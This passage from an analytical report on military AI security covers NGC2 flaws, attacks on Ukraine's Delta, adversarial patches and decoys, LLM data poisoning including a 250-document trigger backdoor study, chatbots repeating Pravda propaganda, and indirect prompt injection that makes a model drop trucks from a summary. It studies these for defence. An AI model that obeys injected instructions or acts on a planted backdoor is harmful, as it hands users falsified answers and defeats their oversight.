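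Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system did not log what users did. It also ran third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessments. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) adds that Chiulli complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

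These weaknesses make each other worse. If a system neither limits access nor logs activity, an intruder with one stolen login can reach everything without anyone noticing. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access". The counts of 200 vulnerabilities are weaker evidence, because some may have turned out to be harmless. They mainly show how much checking remained.

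Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but the flaws Chiulli counted were in third-party applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, the Army said its fixes let a test on 15 September go ahead without delay. The first reports said the Army had fixed everything immediately, but in a later version of the Reuters story, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, Stone (2025) quotes Garciga as saying that many fixes had taken days or weeks and that he thought one application still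 had vulnerabilities.

These accounts are compatible if the memo described an early version that improved quickly. The ten days between the memo and the test were enough to patch code or switch on logging, but labelling all the data and making every application enforce the labels would normally take longer. The officials' statements don't explain how much of that labelling and enforcement work they had done.

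By August 2026, officials were describing a more orderly process in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). They said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that scanning continues afterwards. NGC2 had more than 40 applications by then. During a test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. This is a real advance on a system that could not monitor what its users were doing, though the officials did not say whether the application was compromised or the alarm was false. They also told Axios less about Chiulli's first complaint, that everyone could open everything.

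Soldiers had also forced a change to the login process, because an earlier version made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. They now log in once, and the system runs further checks in the background. That is probably the right choice, since troops tend to find ways around security they can't use, but it makes the background checks more important because an enemy could capture a tablet that is already logged in.

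There is less public evidence on how NGC2 copes with lost contact. Army evaluators judged its communication links resilient after a test in January and February, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. However, the test had not fully stressed the links, and the evaluators left poor or lost connections and system vulnerabilities for later events. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* reports that a division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks in a May exercise, but gives no results. In July's large desert exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

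The Army then declared NGC2 ready to spread to more units. In U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the commander of the division that tested it called it "functional but not optimized". In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reports that the first stage extends the shared data layer to I Corps in the Pacific, where thousands of miles may separate units and Anduril expects intermittent communications. The Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, so it will have more outside code to check.

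### The attempts on Ukraine's Delta system

Delta gives Ukrainian commanders and soldiers a constantly updated picture of the battlefield from drones, satellites, cameras and other sources. The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers* describes several attempts to break into Delta in 2022, all of which targeted its users.

In August, attackers built a website that imitated Delta and obtained the data of one user who logged in there. In early November, hackers who had taken over the Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhny, then head of Ukraine's armed forces, used it to announce that they had hacked Delta. The Record reports that they had gained only limited access to Delta's information, and that Russian propaganda played up the breach.

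In mid-December, attackers used a defence ministry employee's hacked email account to send Delta users messages warning them to update their digital certificates. Security Affairs reports that the attackers also used messaging apps, and that the attached document imitated genuine digests from a police unit in Zaporizhzhia. The instructions led users to install two programs that steal documents, emails and browsing data. The installation files had valid-looking digital signatures. A signature shows which key signed the data, but it doesn't show that a program is safe or that a position reported to headquarters is true.

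The ministry said it had stopped the December attack while it was still in preparation, and nobody has reported that it took data from Delta. So the known losses are one user's data in August and the limited access that hackers announced in November. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone broke Delta's encryption, copied its whole battlefield picture or changed what commanders saw. The accounts come from the ministry and Delta's developers, who have reason to play down the damage, and Russia has reason to exaggerate it. The Record first wrote that hackers had breached the software, then corrected this to "targeted".

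Someone using a stolen login looks authentic to the system, so the damage depends on what that user is allowed to see and how soon someone notices. Delta's developers said they had procedures for recognising suspicious behaviour, and that staff with access to users' personal data had to take regular polygraph tests. According to Chiulli's description, a stolen login could have exposed everything in the early NGC2 prototype without leaving a log.

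### What the allied guidance asks for

The 2025 guidance is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It lists ten practices and gives more specific advice on suppliers, malicious data and drift. Besides the measures below, it covers certified storage, secure deletion, ways to protect private data and regular risk assessments.

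| Measure | Does it presuppose data that stands still? |
|---|---|
| Hash data to detect changes in storage or transit | Yes, because it needs a fixed original |
| Sign the original dataset, and have whoever revises it sign each revision | Largely. People can sign occasional revisions, but not thousands of updates an hour |
| Check data before taking it in, and ask suppliers to certify it | Yes. A certificate describes the data on the day the supplier issued it |
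| Keep a signed ledger of origins and changes that users can add to but not rewrite | No, but cut-off units must merge their ledgers later |
| Encrypt data, control access and use zero trust | No, but it needs current keys and permissions |
| Monitor inputs and outputs for drift | No, but it needs a reliable idea of what is normal |

The ledger suits battlefield data best because it is built to record changes. When the truck moves, the system adds an entry and keeps the old one, so an investigator can later see what a commander knew at 14:32. The guidance also calls for retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. This is sensible, but it would be hard to do at the pace at which the Pentagon added sources to Maven.

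Of the data the guidance covers, data scraped from the open web is the most like live data. It has no original version to hash, and nobody can say how much an honest update should change a page. NSA and its partners suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting a captioned picture only if it appears on many websites. The military equivalent would be to accept that the truck is there only when a drone, a radar and a patrol have all reported it. That makes deception harder, as long as the three reports don't all repeat one source.

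The guidance is less convincing on how to distinguish drift from an attack. It advises that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be a fair rule of thumb in an office, but on a battlefield the weather can change abruptly, and an enemy who covers one more truck with camouflage netting each night produces a slow decline.

Companies also sell filters, known as cross domain solutions, that control what passes from a less secret network to a more secret one. Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, claims that they can help defend AI against poisoned data by enforcing correct formats, limiting values to accepted ranges and logging every transfer. He is chief architect at Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such filters, and he offers no test results. A filter would plausibly stop a malformed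 file or a report of a lorry travelling at 400 km/h. But the supply vehicle's false position would get through, because it is in the right format and the crossroads is an ordinary place for a lorry.

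## Deceiving sensors and the models that read them

The supply vehicle reported a false position because an enemy had deceived its navigation receiver. An enemy can deceive cameras, radars and microphones too. It can also exploit weaknesses in the model that interprets a sensor's measurements, even when those measurements are accurate.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Given a model f and an image x whose correct label is y, the attacker looks for the change d that achieves

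max L(f(x + d), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and ε is the most that any pixel's brightness may change. The attacker picks the change within this limit that makes the model most wrong.

Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a toy model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, sums the results, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. A picture of a truck scores 60. The attacker changes every pixel by one brightness step, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 100, to −40, so the model no longer labels the image "truck". Random changes of the same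 size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 1.

Real vision models are far more complicated, but anyone with a copy of one can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, changes every pixel's value by the full ε in that direction.

### From pixels to painted objects

An enemy can try to hide a truck from a model by putting an adversarial patch on it, which is a printed or painted pattern designed to confuse the model. Changing the pixels in the other side's video would usually require breaking into its network, and an intruder there could do more damage in other ways. The patch's designer works within a limit on the patch's size, rather than on the change to each pixel's brightness, and tries to maximise the model's average loss over many simulated views of the truck.

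A pattern on an object can make a vision model misidentify it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, mentions a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made a model label it a rifle. Fooling a model on the battlefield is harder. A patch that fills 100 × 100 pixels at 30 metres fills only 10 × 10 at 300 metres, and its fine pattern blurs into a few blotches. A camera looking from 60 degrees to one side records the patch at half its width. Low sun, rain and mud change its colours. The attacker also seldom has the enemy's model, so they have to design the pattern on a stand-in and hope that it fools the real one too.

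### RAND's feasibility study

Zhang and colleagues imagined a force hiding one valuable vehicle from an opponent whose AI searched camera images, radar images and intercepted speech. They studied only hiding and left decoys for later work.

To find out what an attacker needs to know, researchers trained a small model to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars and ships. It labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew.

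| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would have scored 10%, so even the least informed attacker did serious damage. Secrecy gained the defender at most ten percentage points. It may help more in the field, because the pictures in this collection are so alike that a good stand-in is easy to build.

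Patches added digitally had cut detection almost to zero, but printed patches worked much less well on a real Jeep. The researchers drove the patched Jeep through desert and dense foliage and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. The printed patches caused errors, such as marking the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work from realistic surveillance distances, which is too big for anything that moves.

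They also calculated that a patch with a 99% success rate would still fail in one frame out of 100, so at 30 frames a second the model would recognise the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which seems unlikely. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a patch that fools the model in one frame will usually fool it in the next.

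The 100-foot limit is also more reassuring for surveillance aircraft than for attack drones. RAND's realistic scenario put the sensor as far as 250 km from the target, but a small attack drone flies right up to its target, which brings it within the range where the patches had an effect.

For radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing one on each vehicle cut a model's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. After retraining on such images, the model scored 56. A human analyst can also use the bright spots to decide where to look.

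In their speech tests, cruder attacks worked better than a sophisticated one against a model that identifies speakers. The sophisticated one, the Carlini-Wagner attack, adds static too faint to notice. It made a transcription model turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward", but it cut the speaker model's accuracy only from 82% to 70%. Ordinary static cut it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool transcription, not speaker identification. But the attack also failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, whereas static and poor sound quality occur on radio links anyway.

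Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied, and that simpler methods were often cheaper and more effective. They were judging the models and attacks of 2022 and warned that this could change. Most of the later evidence from wars concerns the simpler methods.

### Camouflage, decoys and false signals

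Most of those methods are older than AI, and many of them fool people as well as models.

| Method | What it falsifies | Would it fool a person? | What the deceiver has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | The model's reading of an accurate image | Rarely. A person sees a truck with an odd pattern on it | Something about the model |
| Camouflage net | What the sensor can record of a real object | Often | Which sensors are looking |
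| Decoy | The object itself | Often, from a distance | How the real object looks to each sensor |
| False navigation signal | A receiver's position | Yes, if they see only a symbol on a map | The signal's format and roughly where the receiver is |
| False ship report | A ship's position or identity | Yes, for the same reason | The format of the message |

The last row refers to the Automatic Identification System, or AIS. Large ships use it to broadcast their identity, position and course by radio, mainly to avoid collisions. Ordinary AIS messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver can't tell whether a ship sent its true position, its crew entered a false one, or someone on shore invented the ship. AIS also takes its positions from satellite navigation, so false navigation signals near a port can cause many ships to unknowingly broadcast false positions at once.

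A radar satellite can expose some of this. If a tanker reports a position 50 km from where it is, the radar image will show an unidentified ship at the true position and empty water at the reported one. The empty water is the stronger clue because unidentified ships are common. Many small boats don't carry AIS and some crews switch it off, so a force that investigated every unidentified ship would soon have the false-alarm problem described earlier.

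### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images of the Engels-2 air base showed Russian bombers with car tyres spread over their wings. DroneXL (2024), relaying the Barents Observer, later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing at Olenya, an Arctic base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to physically protect the aircraft from drones. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) instead describes them as a way to confuse some cruise missiles, which compare infrared images taken near the target with stored ones. The tyres break up the aircraft's outline, making it harder to match. Russia had also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from real aircraft.

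TWZ, a military news site, presented this as confirmed by the US military, based on remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". But in the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she offers this as a "classic unclassified example", gives no test results and doesn't mention Russia. Her remark supports the claim that tyres can confuse image recognition, but is weaker evidence of why Russia used them or whether they ever saved a bomber.

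On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack several Russian air bases, including Olenya. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) includes a picture, taken by one drone's camera, of a Tu-22M3 bomber with tyres and rubber matting on its wings. The SBU claimed in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that it had hit 41 aircraft. TWZ could confirm from images that the drones had destroyed at least ten bombers, and probably eleven.

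So the tyres did not make the bombers safe. But the raid was a poor test of whether tyres confuse AI, because the SBU said its drones combined AI with human operators, and a person can recognise a tyre-covered bomber on camera. Some drones switched to AI when they lost their signal, but the SBU's statement doesn't give their success rate. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that developers had trained the drones' recognition software on bombers in a museum in Poltava. Without a comparison between aircraft with and without tyres, nobody can say how many drones the tyres misled. Some people who later saw pictures of the bombers mistook the tyres for scorch marks.

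### Decoys in the war with Iran

Deception began before the first strikes of the 2026 war. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), an unnamed Israeli defence official says that the United States parked warplanes in southern Israel to distract Iran while Israel prepared its own jets at a base in the north. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* adds that inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets were used at Israeli and American bases to mislead Iranian analysts of satellite images. Neither article reports what Iran concluded.

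Better image recognition will not defeat every deception. The parked warplanes were real aircraft, so a perfect detection model would have labelled every one correctly. The mistake would have come later, when an analyst or a decision-support system inferred where the attack would start.

Iran used decoys too. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from 3 April that American intelligence could not tell how many of the missile launchers US and Israeli forces had apparently hit were dummies. If, for example, the two forces had hit 100 apparent launchers and analysts thought that 10 to 50 were dummies, the damage assessment would range from 50 to 90 real launchers lost. Commanders would have to decide whether to keep hunting without knowing the true number.

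Some decoys imitate a radar signature instead of an appearance. The American ADM-160 is a small missile that looks like a larger aircraft on radar. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage as the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using the missile over Iran. If air defence crews switch on their radars to track such a decoy, they reveal where the radars are.

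The most widely shared evidence of Iranian decoys was fake. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) found that popular videos of Iranian inflatable tanks, which some posts said came from a fleet of 900,000, were AI-generated. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found a digital watermark that identifies AI-made pictures in "satellite" images of aircraft silhouettes painted on Iranian runways. An analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes told The National that another AI-made image, of damage to a US naval base in Bahrain, turned out to show "pretty much exactly ...". An authenticity check would rightly have rejected that image, although what it depicted was roughly true. The same analyst said Washington had in effect told satellite companies not to publish images of the conflict, which made fakes harder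 for outsiders to expose.

### Checking one sensor against another

The usual defense against all these tricks is to compare different kinds of sensor. Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake 10% of decoys for real vehicles, and a force fires only when both report a real one. If their errors are independent, a decoy that fools the camera is no more likely than any other to fool the radar, and the chance that a decoy fools both is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

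Now suppose the enemy builds 5% of its decoys to fool both sensors, perhaps with realistic paint for the camera and metal reflectors for the radar, and that these always succeed. The other 95% fool both sensors 1% of the time, as before. The overall rate is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

Six times as many decoys now get through, and 84% of those that do are the specially built ones.

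Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem. Each would mistake 14.5% of decoys for real vehicles (the special 5%, plus a tenth of the other 95%). An officer who assumed the sensors' errors were independent would multiply 14.5% by 14.5% and expect about 2% of decoys to fool both, when the true figure is about 6%. Making the sensors more accurate against ordinary decoys would hardly help, since halving that error rate from 10% to 5% would only reduce the share that fool both from 6% to 5.2%. Adding a third sensor that caught 90% of all decoys, including 90% of the special ones, would reduce the share that fool every sensor to 0.6%. That sensor would have to measure something the enemy had not thought to imitate, such as engine heat.

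Requiring agreement also makes it easier to hide real vehicles. If each sensor independently recognises 90% of real trucks, both recognise only 81%. A force that acted when either sensor reported a truck would catch 99% of real trucks, but it would also mistake 19% of even the ordinary decoys for real ones. The better rule therefore depends on whether the force worries more about wasting missiles on decoys or about missing a hidden launcher.

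Sensors can also fail together without an enemy's interference. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems keep tracking an object when its label changes. A truck briefly misclassified as a bush, for example, would then stay on the map.

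Cross-checking also takes time. After the June 2025 raid, clouds delayed clear satellite photographs. Radar images, which can be taken through cloud, suggested that the drones had destroyed or damaged at least four Tu-95 bombers at the Belaya base. Photographs from 4 June, three days after the attack, showed three Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s destroyed. That delay is acceptable when counting wrecks but far too long when tracking a moving truck.

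### Does AI make deception easier or harder?

Those who think AI makes deception easier point out that models don't understand what they are looking at. In a 2020 essay for The Forge, Jacob Simpson imagines a system that warns of an attack when the number of Australian transport flights rises sharply. If Australia learns the threshold, it can keep flights just below that level and prepare unnoticed, whereas a human analyst might wonder what the flights were for. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works against one will probably work against all. Simpson adds that a single successful deception might permanently damage a commander's trust in the system. An enemy could then benefit even after the defender had fixed the weakness.

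However, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, argued in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 no longer convinces anyone, because advanced algorithms would lead an adversary to discount it immediately. TWZ quotes him as asking how a decoy could mimic a "pattern of life". An airfield with ten real fighters also has fuel trucks, mechanics, radio traffic and regular flights, and software that combines data on all of these can detect when they are missing. Faking this activity costs far more than an inflatable jet. Hiding has also become harder. The Israeli official told NPR that hacked traffic cameras in Tehran had helped Israel locate Iran's supreme leader, and the Financial Times reported that Israel combined such footage with billions of other data points, though NPR had not confirmed this.

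Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different tasks. Fooling one model that examines one kind of image often takes little effort, as the tyres suggest. Keeping up a false picture for weeks against several sensors takes a lot of effort, and AI probably adds to it by letting a force compare far more data than its analysts could. But American forces had Maven and many kinds of sensor, and still could not tell how many of the Iranian launchers they had hit were real, which is evidence against the strongest version of Allvin's view.

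The usefulness of a trick depends largely on how quickly the deceived side notices and adapts. Zhang and colleagues think developers can often easily protect a model against a trick once they know about it, so many tricks would work only once. But Moore complained of models that developers updated perhaps twice a year, and warned that if retraining a model to recognise planes covered with tyres takes six months, the enemy can cover them with something else the next day. At the same event, the moderator cited a colleague's estimate that Russian tactics change every week. Central Command was testing tools that would let its own staff label new images and retrain a model.

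Faster retraining only helps after someone has discovered the deception, and a force seldom looks again at a road where its model reported nothing.

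## Corrupting what a system learns and looks up

Retraining a model quickly has its own risk, because the new data comes from places the enemy can reach. An enemy can poison a decision-support system by corrupting its training data, influencing the reports it keeps learning from in the field, or planting documents that a language model looks up to answer questions.

| Route | What the enemy needs | When it takes effect | How the defender undoes it |
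|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A place in the collection, often months or years ahead | After the next training run | Remove the data and train again |
| Updates from the field | Influence over what sensors or users report | Gradually, as the model learns | Go back to an earlier copy and lose what it has learned since |
| Retrieved documents | A document that the search will find | When someone asks a matching question | Delete the document and warn everyone who received the answer |

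### The study of 250 poisoned documents

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it web pages. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is called post-training. The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov, so poisoned text on the public web could affect the models that military staff use.

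Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

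The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Clean documents also almost never contain the trigger, so training on them probably does little to make the model unlearn its response to it.

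In a command post, gibberish would be much less dangerous than a fluent answer with a false coordinate. The researchers tested a harmful behaviour in a separate experiment, where they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training them further on a smaller set of examples. The models learned to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors rather than the open web.

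The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. ExecutiveGov therefore goes beyond the evidence when it says that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size". The study shows that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a simple backdoor, but not that anyone could plant a harmful one in a deployed system this way.

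### Getting poison into the collection

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard this is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 web pages from a public archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, 71.9% of these remained after a program had extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the training data:

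0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the collection, which automated commenting could manage. The true number is probably higher, because the poisoned comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers also simulated the attack rather than posting on real sites, whose spam filters might have stopped many of the comments.

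Gibberish is also fairly easy to remove. Some developers have a program rewrite web pages before training a model on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the gibberish lost its effect, but about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose survived.

They then tested whether such claims change a model's preferences, for instance between Boeing and Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time when 0.1% of its training text was poison, compared with 52.5% without poison. Most of this effect disappeared after the model learned to follow instructions from clean examples. It then favoured the attacker's choice 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. That is reassuring about biased opinions, but less so about backdoors, because clean examples would not normally contain the trigger.

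Developers could strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new comments as risky. Each of these measures also removes some honest information, which for a military might include a resident's comment that a bridge has closed.

An enemy can poison training images without breaking into a computer. ExecutiveGov cites a Modern War Institute article on the possibility of an adversary manipulating how its vehicles look in pictures used to train target recognition. Suppose an army paints a white stripe on all its trucks in peacetime, when the other side is collecting satellite pictures. A model trained on those pictures, all of them authentic and correctly labelled, may learn to rely on the stripe, and the army can paint over it when war begins.

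### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual language model, reports that the network has over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number of sites at 150.

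Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected the network was writing for AI models rather than people, a practice they called "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they describe influencing chatbots as only the network's "potential intent".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Russia-linked Pravda network in about a third of their answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found the network's material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

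*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers, but only four of these used the links to support disinformation. All 34 came from prompts about narrow claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers attribute these citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mainly unreliable ones.

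Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. A small retest that UTS (2025) describes as anecdotal found no Pravda links. But the 416 answers behind the 5% figure came from only 13 English prompts on a single day. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, by Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues, describes an audit with 10,000 prompts, but its abstract gives no results.

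The 5% figure is the better guide for ordinary users, who seldom ask about obscure claims. It is less reassuring for military intelligence, because analysts routinely ask narrow questions, such as what one ship is carrying or which unit is in one village. Few reliable public sources will cover such questions, so an enemy might need only a handful of documents to dominate the search results. An article in Lawfare describes how a false story repeated across fringe outlets can fill a data void, after which chatbots reinforce it. Manipulation is therefore still possible where there are data voids, and may work best there.

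A newer study by the British think tank Demos tested models from five companies on 50 claims from a different Russian source, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The source was a fake human rights organisation that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, but 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that the model tested had since been retired and was never part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral said the raw model in the study differed from its finished product. The prompts came from the propaganda itself, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary users would encounter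 it.

A chatbot that cites a page probably found it through a search, so these audits don't establish that Russian sites changed what any model learned in training. The distinction matters for defence because a company can block a website from its search results within minutes but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned. The developers of TildeOpen filtered the Pravda network out of their training data. Such a filter only covers sites that someone has already identified, and registering a new domain costs little.

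### Documents that contain instructions

A planted document can also contain instructions to the model, a technique called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved document as one stretch of text and can't reliably distinguish instructions from information. ExecutiveGov mentions experiments in which researchers used such instructions to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to hijack a smart home system.

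Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise last night's reports on a road, and one report contains an instruction to leave out vehicles. If the model follows the instruction, the officer gets a fluent summary that mentions no trucks. Software can look for sentences that resemble commands, but military reports are full of genuine orders. Limiting what the model can do is safer. If it can summarise files but not send messages or change the map, an injected instruction can spoil one answer but can't leak a file or delete a target. This is less convenient, because a person then has to carry out every step the model could have done automatically.

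Limiting the model's powers does not protect against a false document. Showing the officer the passages behind each answer helps more, but only if the officer has time to read them.

### Learning in the field

A model that keeps learning while in use gives the enemy another way to corrupt it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets.

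More recent models can adapt to new conditions without labelled data, through a process called test-time adaptation. One popular method, Tent, adjusts a model to give more confident answers on its current inputs. This could help a drone's detection model work in rain. However, *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which a small fraction of malicious inputs in a batch could hijack the adaptation. On a battlefield, a few strange objects beside a road might change how the model labels the trucks on it.

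The basic problem is easiest to see in a much simpler system. Suppose a receiver measures the enemy's radio traffic every hour, and software keeps a running average of what is normal, currently 20 units. If a new report is more than 2 units away from the average, the software rejects it and raises an alarm. Otherwise, it moves the average 5% of the way towards the report:

new average = old average + 0.05 × (report − old average)

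The enemy is planning an offensive that will raise its traffic to 30. To avoid setting off the alarm, it first transmits a little more than usual. The first report is 22, which moves the average to 20.1. The next is 22.1, which moves it to 20.2. Each report raises the average by 0.1, so after 100 reports, or just over four days, the average is 30 and the offensive's traffic looks normal. The enemy never entered the network, and every report was accurate and could have carried a valid signature.

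Suppose the traffic really does jump from 20 to 30 overnight because a new division has arrived to stay. The report is 10 units above the average, so the software rejects it and every report after it. The first alarm is useful, but the average never moves, so the alarm goes off every hour until someone resets the system.

The defender could make the system learn more slowly or reject more reports:

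| Step towards each report | Rejection limit | Reports needed to shift the average by 10 | Fastest steady change the system can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 units | 100 | 0.1 units per report |
| 1% | 2 units | 500 | 0.02 units per report |
| 5% | 1 unit | 200 | 0.05 units per report |
| 10% | 4 units | 25 | 0.4 units per report |

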